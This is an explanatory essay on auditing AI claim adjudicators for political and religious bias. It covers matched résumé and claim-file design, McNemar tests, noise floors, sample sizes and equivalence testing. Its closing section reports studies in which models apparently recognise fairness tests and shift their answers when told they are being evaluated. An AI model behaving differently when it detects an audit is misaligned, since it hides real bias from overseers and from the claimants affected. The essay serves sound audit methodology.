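Chen and Xiao's experiment shows that this can happen. They asked models to choose between a résumé and the same résumé with an extra section about the applicant's activities. When ties were not allowed, the models chose the longer résumé 58.8 to 63.4 per cent of the time if the extra section hinted at an ethnic background, and 64.8 per cent of the time if it was neutral filler. Without the filler version, the models would have seemed to favour every ethnic group in the study, including Anglo Australians, when apparently they just tended to choose the fuller résumé.

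### What is wrong with the matches

Paired cases are easier to build for race than for viewpoint. The audit in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) used 24,024 pairs of profiles, one Black and one white, with the same education, work history, age and gender. Only the names differed. Every applicant has a name, so a different one does not look out of place. A viewpoint conveys more about a person than a name does, but even names hint at more than race, including education, income and citizenship, as Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) note in *Before a Human Reads the Name*.

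The Republican and Democratic answers are the closest match of the five, since they differ by one word. But that word is also likely to suggest other things about the woman. In the United States, party is associated with race, age, education and whether someone lives in a city or the country, and a model trained on American writing has probably absorbed those associations. The associations can also vary by place. Gift and Gift left out one strongly Republican county in Utah because party labels might have worked differently there, since its population was mostly Mormon and Mitt Romney, a Mormon, was running for president. An auditor can reduce the problem by stating the worker's age, address and schooling in every version, and by testing the pair in several counties, some Republican and some Democratic.

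The church and the humanist group are a worse match. Helping out at a church is ordinary for millions of Americans, while "secular humanist" is a rare label that people tend to choose deliberately. A gap in outcomes could come from how the model treats religion or from how it treats anything unusual. A church has no exact opposite, since most people without a religion do not join a group to express it. The auditor could add a second pair in which both beliefs are uncommon, such as a Quaker meeting and the humanist group, and see whether the gap persists. The church answer also leaves out the denomination. Naming one would make the belief clearer, but "Southern Baptist" or "African Methodist Episcopal" would also suggest the claimant's region or race.

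Comparing across the two pairs is harder to defend because church volunteering sounds like charity and party volunteering sounds like campaigning. A higher approval rate for the church volunteer than for the Republican would therefore not show that the model is biased toward religion over politics.

The chess club is an imperfect placebo too, because chess suggests cleverness and a model might assume that a clever claimant is more reliable about giving notice. Using several placebo cues, such as a gardening club and a bowling league, would show how much approval rates vary between hobbies that shouldn't matter. If chess and bowling differ by 6 points, a 7-point gap between the parties is weaker evidence of viewpoint bias.

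Beliefs also differ in strength, so the two in a pair should be about equally extreme. A volunteer for one party is a fair match for a volunteer for a rival party, but a member of a mainstream conservative group is not a fair match for a member of a revolutionary socialist one. People will disagree about which views are equivalent. A model may also react to extremity on either side, so an auditor interested in extreme views should test them as a separate pair.

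Stated values are the hardest to match, because they can sound like evidence of character. A version of the worker who writes that people should take responsibility for themselves may seem more likely to have phoned her employer in time than a version who writes that people should look after one another. Keita and colleagues had a similar problem with gender. They wrote male and female versions of 2,484 résumés, and five models, including GPT-4o-mini and versions of Llama and Mistral, estimated salaries roughly 1 to 3 per cent higher for the men. But the male versions also used words such as "decisive" and the female versions words such as "empathetic". In a follow-up on 300 résumés, they varied the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns. Where they could detect an effect of the name, title and pronouns, it explained between a third and three fifths of the gap, and the wording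 explained the rest.

The same solution works for values. The auditor writes four versions, pairing each of the two statements with both the Republican and the Democratic volunteer. If approval depends on the statement and not on the volunteer's party, the model is responding to what she wrote about responsibility, which may still be unfair but isn't partisan bias.

### Labels, memberships, names and writing style

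The five versions reveal the claimant's viewpoint through membership. An explicit label, such as "registered Republican", is easier to control because it adds almost nothing else to the file, but it may make the AI respond with unusual care. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (Weeber, Hinz and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and eleven open-weight Mistral, Llama and Qwen models responded to short descriptions that stated each person's traits outright. In a German task about how socially close one could imagine being to someone, human participants rated Muslims lower, while some models rated Muslims above non-religious people. But when the models continued the openings of Wikipedia articles, their text was more toxic about Islam than about Christianity.

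Weeber and colleagues suspect that words such as "Muslim" trigger approving answers that models learned in the last stages of training, though they did not test this directly. If they are right, an audit using only explicit labels could clear a biased adjudicator. Party labels do not seem to draw the same approval. In a hiring task that varied applicants' party registration, gender, race and education, the tuned version of Qwen's 8-billion-parameter model rated registered Republicans 0.44 points lower on a five-point scale. Both the human participants and the tuned models favored applicants with no party.

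An explicit label can also exaggerate a bias. Tamkin and colleagues found that Claude 2.0 favoured non-white people more strongly when the text stated their race than when it gave only a name.

Names are of limited use for signaling a claimant's viewpoint. Very few first names reveal a party affiliation, and a name that suggests a religion, such as Muhammad or Moshe, usually suggests an ethnic background as well. An audit that used only those names could not tell religious bias from ethnic bias. Comparing a Muslim claimant with a Christian claimant, both with Arabic names, would help separate the two.

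Writing style is probably the most realistic cue and the hardest to control. Weeber and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Valentin Hofmann and others in which models showed little prejudice when told a person's race but substantial bias when the person wrote in African American English. A claimant's wording might similarly suggest her politics, if she writes "illegal aliens" rather than "undocumented immigrants", or her faith, if she writes that she was "blessed" to find the job. But such phrases can also change how polite or educated she sounds.

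The strength of a cue matters, whatever its type. Chen and Xiao asked their models to guess each applicant's ethnic background from cues of three strengths. Every model was always right with the plainest cues, but success rates ranged from 9 to 69 per cent with the faintest, so a bias that depended on noticing the cue could affect one model and not another. An auditor should therefore use memberships for the main test and repeat it with a plain label and a fainter hint. Software can also search for influential cues that nobody thought to include.

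### Checking the match and fixing the plan

The person who writes the cues has political views and may not notice that one side's volunteer sounds nicer. Before running the audit, the auditor should show the versions to people of different parties and religions. Each person independently rates how strong the belief seems, how favourable the description is and whether it bears on the claim. If Republicans think the Republican volunteer comes across worse and Democrats see no difference, the auditor should rewrite the pair. Averaging everyone's ratings together could hide that disagreement, as it would have in Kahan's experiment.

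Auditors also need to check whether the model recognises the intended trait, using separate conversations so that the question does not reveal the test. Gaebler and colleagues asked their models to identify each invented applicant's race and gender, and the answers usually matched the intended trait more than 90 per cent of the time. In a study by Keita and colleagues, four models recognised the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions at least 98.5 per cent of the time but the white version only 8 per cent, mostly because they answered that they could not tell. Comparisons with the white version were therefore closer to comparisons with someone of unstated race. The same could happen if an auditor used "attends local events" to suggest a moderate.

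Order can also create false differences. If the model sees one file at a time, each version should go into a fresh conversation so that earlier versions cannot influence later ones. If the agency's system compares claimants side by side, the auditor has to run each pair in both orders. When Chen and Xiao did not allow ties, their models overwhelmingly chose whichever candidate came first. The wording and format of the question also matter. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), which varied race and gender, found that wording and format affected results about as much as those traits did.

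Finally, before seeing any results, the auditor writes down the planned analysis, including the number of cases and the significance test. When Gaebler and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's ratings of the real applicants, the result depended on the cut-off for a pass. Black and Hispanic applicants did better than white applicants if only the top rating of 5 counted, white applicants did better if a 4 was enough, and the groups were nearly level if a 3 was enough. These estimates were imprecise, but an auditor free to choose the cut-off afterwards could have reported any of the three results.

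The plan should also cover refusals to answer. Some of the models that Weeber and colleagues tested occasionally declined to make a hiring decision. If a model declines more often when a file mentions a political party, discarding those runs would remove part of the bias from the results. Counting each refusal as a failure to approve would keep that bias in the results.

### Can anyone change only the viewpoint?

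Some scholars doubt that anyone could, even in principle, change a person's race, sex or religion and keep everything else the same. The U.S. Supreme Court assumed this was possible in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), a case about sex discrimination at work, when it described its test as a direction to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann had criticised that view of discrimination in 2018. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status.

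Mossé and colleagues set out this argument. Direct racial discrimination means treating someone worse because of their race. In a causal model, race can be a cause only if it can be changed separately from everything else, a requirement called modularity. But race consists partly of social facts about names, schools and jobs, so nobody can change it separately. For example, if an auditor changes an applicant from Black to white but keeps his name, Jamal, and his degree from Howard University, a historically Black institution, both details now mean something different. On this argument, causal models cannot describe racial discrimination.

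Religion can work the same way. Keeping the Saturday Sabbath is part of being a Seventh-day Adventist, so changing the warehouse worker to a Baptist also meant moving her Saturday shift to Sunday. Kasirzadeh (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, warns more generally that such comparisons can depend on an incoherent theory of what social categories are.

One reply is that an audit changes a cue, not a person. Several defenders of causal models have argued similarly that discrimination occurs when the perception or signals of race cause worse treatment. The reply is especially strong for language models because a model has only the text, whereas a human referee might meet the warehouse worker. If the auditor replaces "Republican" with "Democratic" and the approval rate changes by more than chance would explain, the word caused the change, regardless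 of what the worker's life would have been like as a Democrat.

But it leaves open whether the change counts as discrimination. The model might infer from "Republican" that she lives in a rural area, guess that her phone had no signal, and excuse her late notice. It would then have used her party as very poor evidence about something relevant. Stating in every version that her phone was working would test this explanation, much as the clinic record did for the party rally. Even if the gap then disappeared, claimants whose files did not mention a phone would still have received unequal treatment.

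Mossé and colleagues consider the appeal to perception or signals inadequate and instead compare race to a color. A bird trained to peck at red things pecks at a crimson object both because it is crimson and because it is red, yet nobody can change the object's redness without changing its shade. In their view, race is related to the social features that make it up as red is to its shades, so race can be a cause even though it never changes alone. The auditor has to specify which features make up the trait, and critics can then dispute the list.

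They acknowledge that drawing up the list still takes moral judgement. For the warehouse worker, the list contains only the name of the organisation. Another auditor might decide that being a Republican also involves a rural address, a gun club and a certain way of talking about the government, and change them all together. That audit would better reflect how the model treats the Republicans who actually file claims, but it would be harder to tell which detail changed the outcome.

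## How do auditors tell a real difference from noise?

Suppose an auditor runs 2,000 claim files through an AI adjudicator twice, describing the claimant once as a Republican volunteer and once as a Democratic one. Some pairs will get different rulings even if party has no effect on the rulings, because a model can rule differently when it is given the same file again. The auditor has to work out whether the differences favour one party by more than chance would explain.

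### Counting the pairs that disagree

The results fit in a small table.

| | Democratic version approved | Democratic version refused |
|---|---|---|
| Republican version approved | 1,005 | 95 |
| Republican version refused | 55 | 845 |

The model approved 55 per cent of the Republican versions and 53 per cent of the Democratic ones. The signed gap is therefore 2 percentage points in the Republicans' favour. All of it comes from the 150 discordant pairs, those in which the two versions got different rulings. If b is the number of pairs approved only as Republican, c the number approved only as Democratic, and n the number of pairs, then

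signed gap = (b − c) / n = (95 − 55) / 2,000 = 2 points.

If party makes no difference, each discordant pair is equally likely to favour either side, like a coin toss. McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, measures how far the split is from even:

(b − c)² / (b + c) = 40² / 150 = 10.7.

An even-handed model would produce a statistic this large only about once in 1,000 audits, which statisticians write as p = 0.001. By convention, a result counts as statistically significant if p is below 0.05, which here means a statistic above 3.84.

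Now suppose a smaller audit of 400 pairs finds 20 claims approved only in the Republican version and 10 only in the Democratic version. The gap is larger, at 2.5 points, but the statistic is only 3.3 and p is about 0.07. The 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of true gaps that fit the data, runs from −0.2 to 5.2 points, so the audit can't rule out either no bias or a 5-point bias in favour of Republicans.

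Software offers several versions of the test. The traditional choice for small samples is the "exact" version, which calculates the coin-toss probabilities directly and gives p = 0.10 for the 20 to 10 split. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five versions across 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. The exact version was set to allow false alarms in 5 per cent of cases but raised them in only 2 per cent on average, and this caution makes it miss more real differences. Fagerland and colleagues recommend the "mid-p" version, which gives the observed split half weight and puts p at 0.07 here.

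### How often does the model disagree with itself?

The noise floor is how much the results differ when the identical case runs twice. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Instability Floors* by running each of 16 invented medical cases up to ten times with the same wording. Each case required six yes-or-no decisions. For a model that the service identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, two runs gave different decisions 8.7 per cent of the time. Across six models the figure ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 per cent, and neither a model's size nor its maker predicted it.

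The noise floor also varied by type of decision. The Haiku model's answers changed in 2.2 per cent of comparisons about intensive care, but in 17.9 per cent of those about whether to urge caution with controlled drugs. The prompt gave no criteria for the controlled-drugs decision, which may explain some of the inconsistency. An auditor therefore needs to measure the noise floor for the specific model and decision being tested.

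A small pilot in the same study shows what can happen otherwise. When the patient became a Black woman on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, 6 of 24 decisions changed. That looks like bias until one learns that 5 of 24 changed when the patient stayed the same. (A wording error in some of the reference prompts affected both counts, and Bellibatlu and colleagues draw no conclusion about bias from them.)

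If an auditor ignores the direction of the differences, an even-handed model can look biased even when each version is run several times. Suppose a model approves borderline files half the time, whichever party the claimant supports. In five runs of each version of one file, it might approve the Republican three times and the Democrat twice, a difference of 20 points. On the next file, it might approve the Republican once and the Democrat four times, a difference of 60 points the other way. Over many such files, the average absolute difference would be about 25 points. With 50 runs of each version, it would still be about 8 points. The signed differences would average close to zero, because those favoring one party would offset those favoring the other.

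*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) also points out that sampling noise inflates several common measures of how much a model's performance varies between groups. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *MIRAGE*, a proposed benchmark for anti-Muslim bias, use a measure with the same problem for decisions about loans, refugees and jobs. Their main score is the average absolute difference between matched cases. They take five samples of each prompt but describe no identical reruns for comparison. They also made the evidence deliberately ambiguous, and a model is likely to be least consistent on ambiguous cases. A fair model could therefore get a high score. They plan to report a signed version of the score too, which would be the better measure.

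Auditors can interpret an average of absolute differences only by comparing it with the same average for identical files. They can run the Republican version ten times, split the runs into two sets of five, and calculate the average absolute difference between the sets. If that is also 25 points, the 25-point difference between the parties is not evidence of bias.

But a model can match its noise floor and still be biased. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that, for a yes-or-no decision run once per version,

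expected share of discordant pairs = average noise floor of the two versions + (difference in approval probability)².

Squaring the bias makes it hard to see. The model that granted the warehouse worker's appeal 60 per cent of the time for one party and 45 per cent for the other has an average noise floor of 48.75 per cent. Its 15-point bias raises the share of discordant pairs to only 51 per cent. A 2-point bias would add 0.04 points.

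Auditors can miss a bias completely if they measure the noise floor, the rate at which repeated runs disagree, on only one version of a claim. Suppose a model approves the Democratic version 50 per cent of the time and the Republican version 30 per cent. Its rulings on the two versions will differ half the time, exactly as often as two runs of the Democratic version. The signed difference in approval rates, 20 points, clearly shows the bias.

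The reruns must also involve as much randomness as the comparison between viewpoints. Some systems accept a seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) varied patients' race and sex and used the same seed for both patients in a pair. One open-weight model, Ministral 3 14B, changed its decision about strong opioids in 16.0 per cent of identical reruns with different seeds, but in only 8.6 per cent of pairs in which the patient's name changed and the seed did not. The second figure was lower because sharing a seed removed some of the randomness. When both the name and the seed changed, the model changed its decision in 18.9 per cent of pairs, slightly above the noise floor of 16.0 per cent.

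If the agency runs its model at a temperature above zero, the audit has to use the same temperature. Setting it to zero can distort the result. A model that approves Republicans 51 per cent of the time and Democrats 49 per cent might, at temperature zero, approve every Republican and refuse every Democrat. It also may not remove all the noise. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that it eliminated disagreement between repeated runs in three of the four models they ran on their own computer, but a model hosted by an outside company still gave inconsistent answers 2.3 per cent of the time.

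Taking a majority vote over several runs has a similar drawback. Five-run votes cut the Haiku model's noise floor by 39 per cent, but they would widen the biased model's gap between the parties in the warehouse worker's case from 15 points to about 28.

### How many pairs does an audit need?

The number depends on the smallest gap the auditor wants to detect and on how many pairs are discordant. If g is the gap and d the discordant share, both written as fractions, the approximate number of pairs is

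n = 7.84 × d / g².

This gives the audit 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent significance level, so it would detect a true gap of that size four times out of five. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives the fuller formula, which produces almost the same answer when the gap is small.

| Discordant share | Pairs needed for a 2-point gap | Pairs needed for a 1-point gap |
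|---|---|---|
| 5% | 980 | 3,920 |
| 10% | 1,960 | 7,840 |
| 20% | 3,920 | 15,680 |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of pairs, while doubling the discordant share only doubles it.

An auditor who guesses the discordant share wrongly can correct the sample size partway through. *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test* (2026) describes how clinical trials do this. Researchers keep the target difference fixed and look only at the total number of discordant pairs, not at which side they favour. An auditor who does the same can add pairs without being influenced by the result so far.

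Rearranged, the formula gives the smallest gap that an audit of a given size can reliably detect: 2.8 × √(d / n). *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) compared two methods for answering questions about videos. Of the 200 items, 35 were discordant, so the smallest reliably detectable difference was 8.3 points.

Small bias audits have the same weakness. In *Qistas*, Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026) plan to test whether models treat Iraq's religious and regional groups alike. One part uses 50 pairs of requests to see whether a model refuses one group's requests more often. If the model refuses only one of the two requests in 30 per cent of pairs, the test could reliably detect a difference only if at least about 84 per cent of those refusals fell on the same group, a gap of roughly 20 percentage points in refusal rates. They published that limit before testing any model, so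 readers should know that a null result would not prove equal treatment.

Ordinary sample-size calculators can mislead because many assume two separate groups of cases. Kotawala gives an example in which three common tools produce a figure of 515 pairs after a tempting but wrong adjustment for pairing, when the right number is 1,028.

Decisions on borderline files vary more than decisions on clear ones, but auditors need fewer borderline files to detect the same bias. For example, if a bias lowers the log odds of approval by 0.3, it creates a gap of about 7 points among files that the model would otherwise approve half the time, and an auditor needs roughly 700 pairs to detect it. For files that the model would otherwise approve 95 per cent of the time, the gap is only 1.6 points and the auditor needs about 3,200 pairs.

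Running the model is cheap. Young and Matthews bought more than 37,000 responses from commercial services for less than $15, though their cases were far shorter than a typical claim file. Writing and checking thousands of different files takes much more effort than running the model, so auditors often reuse a few.

### Running the same file many times

Two thousand pairs could mean 2,000 files run once per version or 40 files run 50 times. The second design measures the difference precisely for those 40 files, but the result may not generalize to others. If the model treats Republicans worse only when the employer is a university, and three of the 40 employers happen to be universities, the measured difference would come from those three and could change with a different sample of files.

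The first part of Young and Matthews's study used only six cases, which limited how strong its evidence could be. If all six had leaned the same way, the chance of that happening by luck would be 3 per cent, the same as six coin tosses all landing heads or all landing tails. Running each case more times could not have made the evidence any stronger than that. In the second part, they added 50 cases written by a clinician and averaged all the runs of each case before testing, so that the unit of analysis was the case, not the run.

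The cost of reuse depends on how similar the results from one file are. If each file supplies m pairs and the correlation between their signed differences is r, the auditor should divide the number of pairs by

1 + (m − 1) × r.

Alseelawi and Aljumaily allow for two pairs per template and a correlation of 0.3 between them, which makes 100 pairs equivalent to about 77 independent ones. With 50 pairs from each of 40 files, even a correlation of 0.1 makes 2,000 pairs equivalent to only about 340. The p-value for the 95 to 55 split would then be roughly 0.18 instead of 0.001.

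Mixed-effects regression handles repeated files without averaging the runs first. A simple version is

log odds of approval = α + βV + u + wV,

where V is 1 for the Republican version and 0 for the Democratic one. The auditor is mainly interested in β, the average effect of party. The term u differs from file to file and allows for some claims being stronger than others. The term w also differs by file and allows the effect of party to be larger in some than in others. Leaving out w assumes that every file shows the same bias, which can make β look more certain than it is. Auditors can add similar terms for anything else they reuse, as *The Audit Decides the Verdict* did for applicants' names.

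### Testing many viewpoints at once

The five versions of the warehouse worker's file can be paired in ten ways. Testing each pair on four types of claim and three models makes 120 comparisons. At the 5 per cent level, about six of these would show a "significant" gap by chance even if the models treated every viewpoint the same, so an auditor who reported only those six would be presenting noise as a real difference.

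The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of comparisons. The 95 to 55 split, with its p-value of 0.001, would pass as one of 20 comparisons, where the threshold is 0.0025, but fail as one of 100, where it is 0.0005. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) uses this correction in software that generates many possible cues for loan, hiring and university admission files and tests them one by one. Holm's method is somewhat less strict because it applies Bonferroni's threshold only to the smallest p-value and relaxes it step by step for the rest. The Benjamini-Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the results an auditor reports, which suits a broad search for problems to investigate further.

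Which comparisons auditors correct together can change their conclusion. Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons across 17 models, and 25 had p-values below 0.05. None remained significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction across the whole study. But six remained significant after Holm's correction within smaller sets of seven, and all six showed a higher pain rating or more opioids for Black patients than for white men. A reader could fairly call this either no evidence of bias or weak evidence of bias in favour of Black patients.

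Results near the threshold can also change even when the data stay the same. One of Young and Matthews's corrected p-values moved from 0.064 to 0.044 between two runs of their analysis because their software estimated p-values by random simulation and had drawn different random numbers. They fixed the procedure and disclosed the change. An auditor should name one main comparison in advance, such as Republican against Democratic across all claims, and treat the others as exploratory.

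### When opposite biases cancel

A single average can also hide bias. For example, half of 2,000 pairs might concern workers who quit over a pay cut, and half workers fired for missing shifts.

| Type of claim | Approved only as Republican | Approved only as Democratic | Signed gap | McNemar statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quit over a pay cut | 30 | 70 | −4 points | 16 |
| Fired for missing shifts | 70 | 30 | +4 points | 16 |
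| All claims | 100 | 100 | 0 points | 0 |

Both halves show a gap that chance would produce less than once in 10,000 audits, but the gaps cancel out, so the overall result looks perfectly fair. Comparing the share of discordant pairs with the noise floor would not help much, because a 4-point bias adds only 0.16 points to that share. The model's leniency towards Democrats who quit does not help a Democrat who was fired.

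Auditors can keep opposite biases from cancelling out unnoticed by choosing in advance the types of claim in which a model might plausibly favour different sides, and reporting the signed gap for each. This requires more data, because with 10 per cent of pairs discordant, each type needs its own 1,960 pairs to detect a 2-point gap. Detecting a 2-point difference between the gaps in two equally large types takes 7,840 pairs in total. If nobody knows which types to look at, the mixed-effects regression can help, provided auditors run each file several times. Opposite biases would leave β near zero but make w vary widely between files.

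### Showing that a gap is small

An agency usually wants to know that its system is fair, but a p-value above 0.05 does not establish that. The 400-pair audit found no significant gap, yet its data were compatible with a 5-point gap. Almost any system could pass if the auditor tested too few cases.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The auditor first fixes a margin, the largest acceptable gap, and then tests whether the data rule out a larger gap in either direction. To pass, the 90 per cent confidence interval for the signed gap must fall entirely inside the margin. Suppose that 200 of 2,000 pairs have different outcomes, with 102 favouring one viewpoint and 98 the other. The interval then runs from about −1.0 to 1.4 percentage points, which supports equivalence within 2 points but not within 1. The 400-pair audit would fail at either margin.

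A statistically significant gap can still pass an equivalence test. The 95 to 55 split has a 90 per cent interval of about 1 to 3 points, so the model favours Republicans but counts as "equivalent" within a margin of 5 points. That is reassuring only if 5 points was a sensible margin.

Young and Matthews show how much the margin matters. They compared how often models offered an opioid to different patients in the 50 clinician-written cases. The rates were equivalent within 10 percentage points in 229 of 238 comparisons, but within 5 points in only 170. About half of the model configurations also offered the reference patient an opioid at least 95 per cent of the time, so other patients could not have been offered one much more often. These results would not justify calling the models fair to within a few points.

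Showing that outcomes are equivalent takes slightly more data than detecting a difference. If the true gap is zero and 10 per cent of pairs have differing outcomes, an audit needs about 2,140 pairs for an 80 per cent chance of showing that the gap is smaller than 2 percentage points, and about 8,560 pairs for 1 point.

Even a large audit can miss a bias because of a fault such as the model failing to detect the cue or the software misclassifying its rulings. Auditors can check for such faults with a planted disparity, a known bias that someone inserts on purpose. A colleague could secretly change 40 Republican approvals to refusals in a set of 2,000 pairs, which would move the signed gap exactly 2 points against Republicans. If the analysis does not show that change, it contains an error.

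Changing the results tests only the analysis. To test the rest of the audit, the colleague can add an instruction telling the model to demand stronger proof from Republicans. If no gap appears, the cue may be too faint or the model may not have followed the instruction, and finding no gap without the instruction would be weak evidence that the model is unbiased. The planted bias should be about as small as the one the auditor wants to rule out, because an audit that detects a 20-point bias could still miss a 2-point one. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* combined planted disparities with equivalence tests.

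### What size of gap matters?

If an agency decides 100,000 claims a year and 5,000 of the files show support for a party the model disfavours, a 1-point gap in refusal rates means 50 extra refusals a year and a 2-point gap means 100. A 1-point gap would mean 1,000 extra refusals if every file revealed a disfavoured viewpoint, but most files don't.

The auditor also has to adjust for the mix of cases in the test. Suppose an audit of borderline cases finds a 7-point gap, one claim in five is borderline, and the model treats clear cases evenly. The average gap across the caseload is then 1.4 points, or 70 extra refusals among the 5,000 claimants. All 70 people would have borderline claims, so they would have trouble proving on appeal that the ruling was wrong.

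An agency can use such figures to set its margin before the audit. If it considers 50 politically biased refusals a year unacceptable, its audit must be able to detect a 1-point gap, which takes about 7,840 pairs if 10 per cent of pairs have different outcomes. A 400-pair audit would be too small because it could reliably detect only gaps of at least 4.4 points, or about 220 refusals a year.

The margin is a judgement about which risks are worth the cost of testing. Smaller gaps can still be unlawful. The FEMA crew in Florida broke the law by skipping just 11 homes.

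## Does an audit result hold once the system is in use?

An audit with enough pairs can show that a model's signed gap is smaller than a chosen margin, but only under the conditions of the test. The auditor may have used tidier files than the agency receives, asked a different question from the agency's, or shown the model two nearly identical claimants side by side, which an agency would rarely do. Several recent experiments changed such conditions to see whether the measured bias also changed. Most varied race or gender and none varied a claimant's viewpoint, so they show how much test conditions can matter but not which viewpoints a model favours.

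### Rating claimants and ranking them

Audits of the same models have produced conflicting results, even about which groups the models favour. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) proposes that question format explains some of the conflict. Lukk wrote 75 appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, modelled on 1.3 million GoFundMe campaigns, and put each under names suggesting different races and genders. Fourteen models rated the appeals one at a time from 1 to 5, ranked several side by side, or divided $10,000 among them.

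In the ratings, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than white claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 higher and Asian claimants 0.05 higher. In the rankings, Asian claimants placed 0.067 positions below white claimants, or about one place lower in every 15 rankings. Hispanic claimants placed 0.044 positions lower, which could be chance, and Black claimants did about as well as white claimants. So the advantage in the ratings clearly became a disadvantage in the rankings only for Asian claimants, and the reversal was small.

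The reason for the hardship mattered far more. The models gave $469 more to people whose trouble had an outside cause, such as a layoff, than to people who had caused it themselves, for example by quitting. If a viewpoint cue also hints at who is to blame, an audit could mostly measure the effect of blame.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict*, from September 2026, tested whether the reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. The researchers sent 40,726 requests to Kimi K3, Qwen3.5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They submitted 12 profiles in each field, each under 40 names signalling race and gender. The models rated a profile from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it, or ranked four profiles with ties allowed.

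The reversal did not appear. The main test, fixed in advance, was whether Black job applicants did better under rating than under ranking. The difference was 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.15 to 0.17. None of the 36 planned contrasts between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Black job applicants received ratings 0.047 points higher than white ones, about half the advantage in Lukk's study, but this difference was not significant after the correction.

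How reassuring this is depends on what the audit could have detected.

| Field | Smallest detectable Black–white difference in ratings (points) | In rankings (positions) |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 0.064 | 0.251, or 0.074 with extra data |
| Lending | 0.042 | 0.132 |
| Triage | 0.026 | 0.232 |

The lending and triage rankings could have missed a penalty as large as the one Lukk reported. When disparities were planted in the triage rankings, the analysis reliably recovered those of 0.25 positions or more but could not distinguish 0.05 or 0.10 from zero. In hiring, the researchers added 3,000 rankings, and an equivalence test then ruled out a penalty of more than 0.052 positions. But that test compared Black with white applicants, and Lukk's clearest penalty was against Asian claimants.

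The yes-or-no hiring test appears much more precise, since it could detect a gap of about half a percentage point. It found Black applicants 0.2 points behind, which is well within the range of chance. But the test used only 12 profiles, so this precision suggests that the models gave nearly every version of a profile the same decision. If so, the test reveals little about borderline applicants.

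The researchers also ran Lukk's original appeals through their five models. In both formats, the effect was in the same direction as Lukk's but was not distinguishable from zero. The reversal may depend on something about charity appeals, or on whether the model is allowed to declare a tie. The two studies give an agency no reason to expect a reversal in its own system, but they do not justify certifying a ranking tool based on a rating test.

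The order of the applicants mattered at least as much as who they were. Being first on the list raised an applicant's ranking by 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect, though the data can't establish that the effect of order is larger. Rewording the instructions changed the gap between Black and white applicants' ratings by only 0.01 points when the researchers compared the same applications. The initial estimate was a 0.32-point drop for Black applicants relative to white applicants, but the schedule for that part of the study had accidentally given the Black names weaker applications.

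*In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) argues that any way of displaying answer options is arbitrary and can change a fairness score. It proposes leaving the options out and having the model give its reasons before its answer. That makes sense for comparing models in general, but someone auditing an agency's system can more simply copy the agency's exact format.

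### When the model recognises the audit

Audit recognition, in which a model identifies a case as a fairness test, could make a biased model look fair. Lukk's results are consistent with this. When the appeals in a prompt were identical except for names suggesting race, the typical model split the money equally every time. When the appeals also described different situations, which disguised the comparison, it did so only 2 per cent of the time, and the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121. Some of that rise may be noise, because the average counts the size of each gap regardless of direction, and the disguised prompts gave the models more reasons to vary their awards.

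Lukk offers other explanations for the equal splits. The prompts may resemble bias tests in the models' training data, or the models may have been right to treat equal claims equally. As a control, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* included some rankings of four copies of one profile that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. The models tied the profiles in all of these rankings too, so a tie between a Black and a white applicant is not evidence that the model was hiding a racial preference.

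The researchers then showed models the requests they had received earlier, in a fresh session, and asked the purpose of each. In their own words, the models described 89 per cent of the transparent racial comparisons as fairness or bias tests, but only 2 per cent of the disguised ones. They also described as tests 89 per cent of the comparisons that varied only a hobby or neighbourhood, so they may be responding to the files being nearly identical.

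The wording of this follow-up question strongly affected the models' answers. When "a test of fairness or demographic bias" was one of five options, the models chose it for 70 per cent of the disguised comparisons. They also chose it for 74 per cent of similar rankings that contained no racial contrast, so the option itself apparently prompted the answer.

There is better evidence that telling a model it is being tested changes its behaviour. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for estimates such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. They told the models that a good cause would receive a donation if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and most models' estimates shifted towards that side. When they began the prompt with a statement that it was part of a model evaluation, the shift almost disappeared in Claude Opus 4.7 and reversed in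 Gemini 3.1 Pro. This bias came from the models' own values, and the experiment involved no claimants.

A model can answer differently in a test without detecting that it is being tested. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (Gao and Kreiss, 2025) studied which pronouns six open-weight models chose for people with various physical features. Prompts that looked like test questions or mentioned gender made "they" more likely and "he" less likely. The paper does not claim that the models have a separate internal state for tests. The shift could come from training, because models learn which words tend to follow which kinds of text, and text about gender bias tends to contain careful language. Under either explanation, the test should look like an ordinary claim.

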